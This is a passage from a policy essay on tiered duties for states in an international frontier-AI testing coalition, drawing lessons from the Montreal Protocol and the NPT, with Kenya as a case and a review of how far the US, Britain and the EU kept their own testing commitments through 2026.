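The United States and China host nearly all the leading developers and most of the hardware. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in October 2025 the United States had AI computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries had 79,000 combined. France has Mistral, whose models the paper rates as somewhat below the frontier. Companies in Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the Seoul commitments,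 so those countries might count as host states under a low threshold but not under a high one. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent company, so the British and American governments both have some authority over it.

Other states have the hardware but no frontier developer. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI processors, and Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have large data centres that foreign companies rent. A developer could train a model at one of these sites without the local government knowing much about it. Most remaining countries only use models that others have built.

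### One law for everybody

Suppose forty states join a coalition, three of them have frontier developers, and every member must pass a testing law and employ 25 people who can test a frontier model. The 37 states without frontier developers would then employ 925 testers with nothing to test, while the three host states competed with them for staff. The coalition could report forty testing laws, though only three of them would change what any developer did.

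The uniform testing law would also leave out useful work that a user state can do, such as reporting misuse and preparing for the loss of a foreign model. If criminals use a model to empty bank accounts in Nairobi, Kenya's government may learn of it before the developer does. A hospital that depends on a foreign model needs a plan in case the model fails or the developer's government withdraws it.

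A coalition can instead sort duties into tiers. In the sample below, every member has the duties of a user state, and members with large data centres or a frontier developer have further duties.

| Kind of state | When the duties start | Main duties | Money and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| User state | On joining | Report serious AI incidents within 72 hours; keep critical services running without any one model; refuse untested frontier models in government, hospitals, banks and power networks | Can draw on a common fund |
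| State with large data centres | When a site passes an agreed number of AI chips | Report who trains large models there; keep records for inspectors; turn away developers who avoid testing | Pays for its own inspections |
| Host state | Before a company under its authority starts training a frontier model | Require tests before release; supervise the developer; be able to stop a release; send test summaries to all members | Pays into the fund |

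A state without frontier developers has only limited power to refuse untested models. Kenya cannot stop a student from downloading model weights, but it can tell its ministries and banks to buy only models that come with a test report. Such a rule in one small market would hardly affect a developer, but the same rule in thirty might.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, set unequal duties for rich and developing countries. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person of the main controlled substances. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) notes that these countries could increase their use before taking on limits. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosols, had to be phased out by 1996 in rich countries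 and by 2010 in developing ones. For the chemicals that replaced many CFCs, the dates are 2020 and 2030, according to Switch TV.

China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay to repair it. They joined after the members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund. The Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts pledges up to 2025 at $5.1 billion and payments at $3.9 billion. In 2025 the Fund approved 286 projects for 101 countries and one global project, for a total of $138 million (Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025)). The average of less than $500,000 per project suggests that helping many small states need not be prohibitively expensive.

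The protocol is among the most successful environmental treaties. It has 198 parties, developing countries have phased out CFCs, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. The Fund was only part of the reason, because the protocol also restricted trade with states that stayed outside it and the chemical industry found substitutes fairly quickly.

The staggered dates also created opportunities to cheat. In the 1990s, smugglers brought CFCs into the United States from countries whose factories were still making them. Later, atmospheric scientists found from air samples that emissions of one CFC, CFC-11, had risen after 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. They traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the findings were published and the Chinese authorities acted.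 In November 2025, members were still discussing how to cover parts of the world that lack monitoring, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). Secret AI training leaves no comparable trace in the air, so a coalition would need records of chips and their users.

The Fund's cost has also grown. Members agreed on just under $1 billion in October 2023, the largest sum until then (EnviroNews Nigeria's *MOP35*), and estimates for 2027 to 2029 start at $1.2 billion, according to UNEP. A coalition that promises to pay for its members' capacity should expect requests for money to continue for decades.

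### Nuclear and non-nuclear states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divided its members more sharply. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 could keep their weapons. All other members had to renounce them and accept inspection. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. That promise was vague compared with the other members' duties, and it had no deadline.

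The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably prevented a good deal of proliferation. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme also limited the spread, and nobody can say precisely how much the treaty contributed.

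Some members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty cheated. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme at undeclared sites while inspectors visited the declared ones, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sought wider inspection powers in the 1990s. North Korea joined the treaty, built up its nuclear industry, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The resentment has lasted longer. Indian ministers called the arrangement nuclear apartheid, and in 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. In May 2026 the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. The conference's president called this "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

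The two classes of membership are not enough to explain that failure. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three conferences stalled over a regional issue, this time Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that Iran had opened to inspectors. Many states also worried about the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Still, a government deciding whether to accept inspection will notice that inspection did not protect Iran's sites from attack by two nuclear-armed states. Six months later, the divisions over disarmament remained (Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*).

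An AI coalition should sort states the way the Montreal Protocol did. The Protocol gave developing countries lighter duties if their consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals per person was low enough, and those lighter duties had an end date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967, and it is criticised for giving them a permanent privilege. An AI coalition would invite the same complaint if it named the United States, Britain and France as the permanent hosts of frontier developers. It would do better to attach the duties to training a frontier model, whoever does it, and to give host states deadlines at least as strict as everyone else's.

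### Unable or unwilling

Unequal duties are easier to justify if states mostly break their promises because they cannot keep them. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments break treaties mostly because the wording is ambiguous, they lack the money or expertise to comply, or the change takes longer than the negotiators expected, and seldom because they have calculated that cheating benefits them. Sanctions do little about ambiguity, incapacity or delay, so Chayes and Chayes preferred clarification, technical help and patient pressure.

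Downs and colleagues made their orchestra comparison in reply to this school. They argue that help and patience may be enough for an easy treaty, but a demanding one needs punishment strong enough to match its demands.

Each side is probably right about different members of an AI coalition. A user state that hides an incident or lets a ministry buy an untested chatbot avoids some embarrassment and paperwork but gains little else. If it fails to report, the most likely reason is that nobody was assigned to do it. A host state may help its developer win billions in sales by letting it skip a ten-week test. A state with large data centres also profits from asking its customers few questions. User states should therefore get help first, while host states and states with large data centres need to face a credible penalty from the start.

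A state may miss a deadline partly because it can't comply and partly because it doesn't want to. Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the Montreal Protocol's deadline for ending CFC production. Its economy had collapsed, but its factories were earning money from exports. The other members offered help while demanding regular reports and limiting where Russia could sell the chemicals. Donors later paid to close the factories, and production ended in 2000. The parties never had to decide how much of the delay was due to inability.

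An offer of help can distinguish states that are unable to meet a duty from those that are unwilling. If a state says it has no one to examine incidents, the coalition can offer two trained staff and a year's budget. A government that is short of people will usually accept, and one that keeps finding reasons to refuse is probably unwilling. The excuse of incapacity also needs an end date, because a government that can use it forever has little reason to build capacity.

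### Kenya

Kenya belongs to the Network but has no frontier developer. According to its AI strategy for 2025 to 2030, summarised by the International Science Council (2026), the country is short of specialists and research money. Its institute has written tasks for the Network's joint tests without running the models itself, and Adan and colleagues found no documented right for it to keep using them afterwards.

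Kenya has no dedicated AI law either, but only partly because it lacks capacity. A bill before the Senate would have created an AI Commissioner to register systems, audit them and investigate complaints, with fines of up to 5 million shillings and prison terms for some offences. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that a committee rejected it in October because it thought the penalties and paperwork would drive out small local firms. Most of these firms adapt open-source tools for farming, health care, lending and education. The committee wants legislation to wait for a national policy, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. That is a reasonable political judgement, and a coalition would waste everyone's time if it treated it as incapacity and sent a consultant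 to draft another bill.

If every member had to meet the same entry condition, Kenya would have to pass a law for frontier developers, though it has none. Under the duties in the table, Kenya would instead need an office to receive incident reports, a purchasing rule for public bodies and banks, and a plan for outages. The purchasing rule might need new legislation, but none of the three would burden a start-up that adapts an open model for farmers, unless it sold a frontier model to a bank.

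They would also leave out much of what worries Kenyans. The government's special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, has emphasised protecting children, and Kenya is working with Australia, Britain and others on a safety declaration (Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026)). *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) argues that a model can pass every frontier test and still do damage where courts, regulators and public services are weak. Orembo, who helps draft Kenya's AI policy, gives the example of translation systems that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides", an error that a frontier test for biological weapons would not catch. Host states should therefore have to include some languages and uses that matter to user states, or those states will be enforcing a standard that does little for them.

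In September 2026 Kenya signed a joint declaration on responsible AI and research with the developer Anthropic (Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). Agreements like this may bring expertise quickly, but a government that relies on a company to understand that company's models is badly placed to refuse one of those models.

### Making up for missing capacity

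Mutual recognition, under which one state accepts another's test results without repeating the tests, is the remedy that requires the fewest resources. It suits dangers that are the same everywhere. If competent testers in London find that a model helps a novice make a virus, Kenya gains little by repeating the tests. Mutual recognition works badly for local languages, since the Network's automated judges were especially unreliable in Kiswahili. A user state also has to trust the tester, so it should at least receive the methods and a summary of the results, and be able to ask for a second opinion.

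A regional laboratory could do the local work. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposed one for the continent, and Orembo proposes running it through the African Union because 54 countries can't each build their own. Suppose a laboratory costs $20 million a year and each country needs another $1 million to cover its own languages and incidents. A country acting alone would pay $21 million, while ten countries sharing one laboratory would pay $3 million each.

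Local tests can require little computing power. Adan and colleagues describe a Ugandan group, Sunbird AI, that studied speech recognition with about 20 hours of processor time. Skilled staff and lasting access to models are harder to get than hardware for such work. Access matters most, because none of the twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues examined had a documented chance to test a model before its release.

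A regional body can take years to set up. African governments adopted a treaty for a common medicines agency in 2019, and the agency appointed its first director-general in 2025. A smaller group could start sooner. Eswatini launched a standards centre in October 2026 that aims to make African businesses less dependent on outside assessments (Omelo, *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*). Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* suggests a role for the planned Africa AI Council.

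Until a laboratory opens, a user state could hire a third-party evaluator. This is fast, but the evaluator's staff leave with their expertise, and they may be lenient with a developer if they hope to get access to its next model. The coalition's fund should therefore pay the evaluator, and the contract should require local staff to work on the test. Host states would have to require developers to give the evaluator access, because few companies would share an unreleased model at the request of a small country.

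Phased deadlines give these measures time to work, though ten years would be far too long for AI. A user state might have one year to begin reporting incidents, two to adopt the purchasing rule and three to join a laboratory. A host state should get no grace period, since its developer may release several models in a year.

Britain has offered more immediate help. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was "opening up the capabilities and expertise" of its AI Security Institute to other countries. The government had just put another £500 million into a package that includes frontier testing, cyber-defence and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. Its announcement does not specify which countries qualify, who pays, or whether visiting staff could work on unreleased models.

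The institute cannot promise that last form of help by itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. If an American company withdrew its consent, Britain and every country relying on it would lose access. The offer is most useful for training people and checking other institutes' work, and a coalition should not make it the only source of test results for thirty countries.

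For a country like Kenya, the sensible combination is to accept other states' tests for weapons and hacking risks, share a laboratory that tests how models handle local languages and uses, and send staff to Britain while the laboratory is being set up.

### If a developer moves

The duties in the table would follow a developer that moved to a country with lighter duties, a move that critics of tiers may worry about. A user state that admits a frontier company becomes a host state before training starts, with no grace period, and if it has no testing law it cannot let the training begin. Members could also refuse to supply that state with chips until it was ready.

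A company might also avoid supervision without moving its headquarters, by training a model in a second country and releasing it through a subsidiary in a third. Each government could then say that one of the others was responsible. The coalition could hold all three responsible until they name one of themselves to supervise the model, and reports from states with data centres would show whether anyone had failed to declare a training run. This check depends on data-centre operators knowing their customers, and it might still miss a developer that splits its training among several sites, each below the reporting threshold.

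### If a user state builds a frontier model

Some user states want to become host states. Kenya's strategy aims to make the country a net exporter of home-grown AI. In The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*, Thigo describes this as moving "from being merely a user to a creator of technology". Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized countries to pool their chips, researchers and data to build frontier models together. They expect the most expensive training run to cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, so very few countries could become host states alone. Countries could do so in partnership, and the coalition would then need to know which partner would supervise the joint work.

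The IAEA has dealt with a similar change. Since the 1970s it has suspended most inspection rules for countries with very little nuclear material. Under the original terms, some of them did not have to report a new nuclear facility until shortly before fuel arrived. In 2005 the agency's board tightened the terms so that a country must report as soon as it decides to build. Saudi Arabia kept the old terms while it was building a research reactor, and gave them up only at the end of 2024. An AI coalition should use the stricter rule from the start and require notice when a government or company commits money to a frontier training run. This would give the state a year or so to set up a regulator.

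### Who writes the rules

Tiers might also let a few host states write the rules for everyone else. Orembo reports that at the UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, a delegate from Pakistan complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister added that concentrating AI infrastructure also concentrates the evidence about its risks. Host states know more about frontier models, so a coalition should listen to them, but they have an interest in light duties for themselves and strict ones for possible rivals.

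The Multilateral Fund's executive committee has seven developed and seven developing countries. If they cannot reach a consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so neither group can outvote the other. An AI coalition could use the same rule for decisions about its fund, its thresholds and the duties of user states.

The United States would probably not let user states decide how to test its companies' models for biological weapons, and there are good security reasons to limit who sees those tests. It might let them vote on which languages and everyday dangers testing must also cover. An American developer could then have to run Kenya's fraud tasks before releasing a model.

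## Whether founding states that weakened their own testing can demand it of others

A state that passes a testing law or changes its purchasing rules to join a coalition is trusting the founders. It will want to know whether they will keep the rule, whether they follow it themselves, and whether they want it for safety or for business. The United States, which would supply most of the chips, cancelled its mandatory reporting of safety tests in January 2025, and by June 2026 it was asking companies for early access to their models.

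### Why a founder's conduct matters

Economists say a government has a credible commitment problem when it has good reason to make a promise but better reason to break it once others have acted on it. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how England dealt with this problem. Lenders were wary because English kings sometimes stopped paying them, as Charles II did in 1672. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown could borrow more because it could no longer change the terms of a loan without Parliament. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and interest on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

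Sussman and Yafeh objected in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006) that British interest rates stayed high for decades after the 1688 revolution and rose in wartime. A new institution may need a generation to earn trust, which is longer than an AI coalition can wait.

Governments can speed this up. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished tying one's hands, which means arranging to suffer later for backing down, from sinking costs, which means spending money now that a bluffer would not spend. A testing law ties a founding state's hands for as long as it remains in force. Funding a testing institute is a sunk cost, which shows that the government is serious this year but is much weaker evidence that it will be serious next year.

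Even a founder that never changed its position could exempt itself from its own rule. Finnemore (2009), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, argued that a dominant state can hardly avoid some hypocrisy, because the general principles it proclaims will sometimes conflict with its interests. Too much hypocrisy erodes the legitimacy that makes other states follow willingly. Farrell and Finnemore (2013), in *The End of Hypocrisy*, added that allies had often found it convenient to ignore American lapses, until leaked documents made that difficult. If they are right, a double standard on AI testing would damage American legitimacy, since any applicant can look up what American law requires.

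Founding members can sometimes enforce an entry condition that they don't meet themselves. In 1993 the European Union told the countries of central and eastern Europe that they must protect minorities before they could join. France, a founding member, has never signed the main European treaty on the subject. Kelley (2004), in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, examined laws on ethnic minorities in Estonia, Latvia, Romania and Slovakia. Governments there usually changed their laws when membership depended on it, and seldom when outsiders used persuasion alone. They wanted membership enough to accept the double standard. A coalition with plenty of computer chips to offer could probably impose a double standard too, though it should expect applicants to do what the rule says and little more.

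Suspicion of a commercial motive is harder to answer. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) argues that the compulsory tests Amodei wants would add little work for Anthropic, which already does much of what they require, but would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Anthropic's published proposal, which exempts companies with small AI revenues and research budgets. A rival about to outgrow the exemption would have more reason to complain. The paper also notes that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only in domestic use, and exceptions of this sort make outsiders doubt the principle.

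### Paris, February 2025

The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed in November 2023, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In Seoul six months later, governments agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk. France then broadened the agenda at its AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, which had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Frontier risk came under trust, along with matters such as information integrity.

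The summit's declaration, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, set priorities that included narrowing digital divides, avoiding concentrated markets and limiting AI's energy use. It praised the two earlier summits for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. It did not address the thresholds from Seoul, although the companies were due to publish their safety frameworks by this summit. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed it.

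The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. On its face, Britain was objecting that the declaration was too weak. The American delegation did not include staff from its AI safety institute, and Vice-President Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He also objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies.

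An applicant reading the list of signatories could not have told these positions apart. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, warned at the time that the refusal could undercut Britain's credibility on safe AI.

### Two institutes change their names

On 14 February 2025, three days after the summit closed, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office. It kept testing frontier models throughout, so Britain gave up very little relevant to a testing condition for membership.

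The United States made a larger change. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers training models above a compute threshold to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that Trump considered the reporting requirement burdensome and harmful to innovation.

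In June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Network also dropped "safety" from its name six months later. CAISI kept voluntary agreements with developers and continued to study cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its new tasks were to evaluate the models of America's adversaries and to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An applicant could fairly ask whether its own new testing law would count as burdensome.

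### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit moved further from frontier risk and concentrated on access to AI, skills, science and economic growth. Safe and trusted AI was one of its seven themes. Nearly ninety countries and organisations endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. The initiatives it listed were voluntary, so almost anyone could easily endorse it, and signing did not commit either government to test anything. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

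At the New Delhi summit, a group of developers promised to improve how they test models in different languages and cultural settings, and to publish aggregated information on how people use AI. African researchers had complained about poor performance in local languages, among other problems, so a user state like Kenya may have gained more from New Delhi than from Bletchley.

### Thirty days, by consent

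The US government's attitude to testing changed within three months of New Delhi. CIO Dive attributes the change to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose ability to find software vulnerabilities alarmed officials and the operators of critical infrastructure. On 6 May 2026 the American standards agency NIST announced that CAISI would test new models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. NIST later took the announcement down without explanation.

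Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May that would have allowed the government up to 90 days to review a model. He refused at the last moment, after technology executives and some of his advisers objected to the delay, and told reporters that the order might have got in the way of America's lead. On 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day limit. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) and CIO Dive both present the signed order as a reversal.

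The order works in stages, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) first develop a classified set of benchmarks for a model's hacking abilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. According to its text, the order is not intended to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

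Companies can therefore decline. The benchmarks also cover only hacking, while Amodei's list of risks includes biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A state that copied the American order word for word would fail almost any testing condition supporters have proposed.

No state could copy the rest of it, because the details are secret. Agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmarks and the voluntary framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, found that it had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the starting date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework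 for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

A government has good reason to classify a test of hacking skills, since publishing it might help hackers. But secrecy also prevents applicants from judging whether the founder's test is strict or whether anyone takes it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the evaluations independently. This would help catch errors, but it would do less to reassure the foreign developers that Ropes & Gray expects will hesitate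 to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

The safety accord that six developers signed with Trump in September is no firmer. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, though the accord leaves room for later "laws or regulations". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the companies have until December to hire outside auditors, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

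### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump's order disclaimed any power to license models, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic requiring it to get a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) describes what led to the order. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary. The order followed within about a day. Anthropic said Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company called the flaw narrow and said other developers' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability. Public access to Fable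 5 returned on 30 June.

The government also relied on disputed powers. It cited export-control law, but the software never leaves the country when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Relations between the government and Anthropic were already poor because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, after it sought limits on military use of its models.

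This episode supports each of an applicant's worries to some degree. The policy changed in ten days, and a rule about foreign users applied to allies as well as enemies. Amazon's complaint led to a rival technology company's products being taken off the market, although the complaint may have been correct and made in good faith. Rasser proposes a review agency with its own statute, a standard procedure, proportionate emergency powers and protection against capture by industry or politicians. The agency and its allied counterparts could eventually recognise each other's results. Allies would have little reason to recognise decisions made as they were in June 2026, with hardly any procedure.

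Still, the government showed it was willing to stop a leading American company's best product. Supporters of testing had often doubted that any host state would.

### Three proposals before Congress

Congress could turn this improvised power into law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by 17 September, but none had reached the floor. More ambitious proposals followed, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three pending on 4 December. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

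- **The FRONTIER Act**, as Representative Lori Trahan has revised it, relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July original, which two Republicans led and which would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The revision leaves stronger state laws alone.
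- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. It also relies on independent organisations for the testing.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies used them even internally. The government would set the safety standards, and could limit how fast a company's capabilities grow.

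MONITOR and SAFE would both come close to the strict testing condition, since each would require a decision before release and include a power to refuse. FRONTIER would leave more room for dispute, because a government may find it hard to justify blocking a model when no binding standard defines what is too dangerous.

None of the three bills is law, and any that has not passed by the start of the new Congress in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues are most worried about SAFE's timetable. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. If that happened in July 2027, they would start in January 2029, the month Trump's term ends. An applicant that wanted to see the American rule survive a change of president would have to wait until then for the rule to start.

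### Britain's inspectors without a law

Britain has been steadier but has done less to bind itself. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In December 2026 the government was still putting an international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reports disagreement within the government about how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

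Britain has put in money instead. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute in October, along with £165 million for a biosecurity programme. In Fearon's terms these are sunk costs, and fairly convincing ones. OpenAI and Anthropic are to support the biosecurity programme's new laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which the AI Security Institute tests with the companies' consent. This arrangement may trouble an applicant looking for commercial motives.

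In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors. Britain now has the opposite problem with AI, because its institute has over a hundred technical experts but no legal right to inspect AI companies. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

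Legislation may come through a late amendment that the government tabled in October to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refused. A developer could be covered if, say, a British energy company used its model. Smith objects that Parliament would have about one day to examine the amendment. It would give Britain much of the power it lacks, but broad ministerial discretion is a poor model for a condition of entry, because a coalition could not tell in advance what a minister would require.

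Smith also cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. A founder that legislates alone may therefore get some models later. This helps to explain why Britain wants an international agreement first, and an applicant would give the same reason for wanting the founders to act first.

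### What the EU postponed

The EU also loosened its rules after the Paris summit, though mostly in areas other than safety testing. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. In November 2025 it proposed to delay the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 until as late as December 2027. The delay could last until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

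That proposal left the duties of frontier developers in place. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them a year later, as planned. But the code of practice that explains the duties came out more than two months late, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An applicant could reasonably call this a loss of enthusiasm, but it would be wrong to say that the EU had abandoned frontier testing.

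### Would the founders get in?

The table applies the three testing conditions to the likeliest founders as they stood in early December 2026.

| Founder | A compulsory testing law | Participation in the Network | Making companies follow their frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No; federal testing depends on companies' consent | Yes, though it missed the third joint exercise | Only in some states; California's law already applies |
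| Britain | No; the institute depends on companies' consent | Yes, as coordinator | No |
| European Union | In part; developers must test the riskiest models but need no approval before release | Yes | Mostly, through the AI Act and its code |

All three founding states would meet the easiest condition, which they helped to design, but none would meet one that required a strict testing law. The founder that comes closest has hardly any frontier developers. If Tarvia, the invented host state, enacted the law that its application required, it would have stricter rules than any of the governments judging it.

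The governments' own proposals leave them less open to charges of hypocrisy. Pax Silica requires no testing, so the United States cannot fairly be called hypocritical over its terms. That charge would be fair only if the United States joined a coalition like Amodei's without changing its law. Under Britain's planned Manchester Compact, independent experts would check on developers, which Britain can do today only when developers agree. The EU asks foreign companies to obey the same law as European ones, so it has the best claim of the three to practise what it asks of others.

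### Two ways to read the reversals

A sceptic will conclude that no government should change its laws to satisfy founders like these, whose policies change faster than most countries can legislate. A government that copied Biden's reporting rule in 2024 would have been the only one with such a rule a year later. One that dropped its rule in 2025 to please Washington might have wanted it back by the following summer.

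Others draw the opposite lesson, that an executive order was always a poor way to commit to testing, because one president could sign it and the next could revoke it without a vote or notice to other countries. They would put the testing requirement in a treaty instead.

Some arithmetic shows what a treaty might add. Suppose that a testing law costs Tarvia $3 billion to introduce, and that membership then brings in $1 billion a year. The founders will certainly keep the bargain for the first year, and each year after that they continue with probability *q*. Ignoring interest, Tarvia can expect to receive

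1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1 / (1 − *q*) billion dollars.

If *q* is one half, Tarvia expects a benefit of $2 billion and should stay out, because joining is worthwhile only when *q* is above two-thirds. Now suppose a treaty obliges the founders to keep supplying chips for two years after they decide to leave. Tarvia's expected benefit rises to $4 billion, so it should join even though the founders are no more faithful than before.

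However, a treaty can guarantee little more than notice before a member leaves. The United States gave six months' notice and left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, although the Senate had approved it by a large majority. It left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Presidents had joined that agreement without a Senate vote, which made it easier to leave. A domestic statute would be harder to abandon than either, since a president cannot repeal one alone. The best arrangement would be a treaty whose duties each founder had also written into its own law, much as Parliament's control backed the Crown's loans.

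Sceptics also overlook how much survived. The British institute never stopped testing, the EU kept to its dates for frontier models, and the American institute survived the change of president under a new name. The United States did retreat, but from a duty to report results, not a duty to test. The clearest pattern is that founders kept up the work their institutes could do by consent, and avoided or repealed anything that bound them.

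### Holding founders to the same terms

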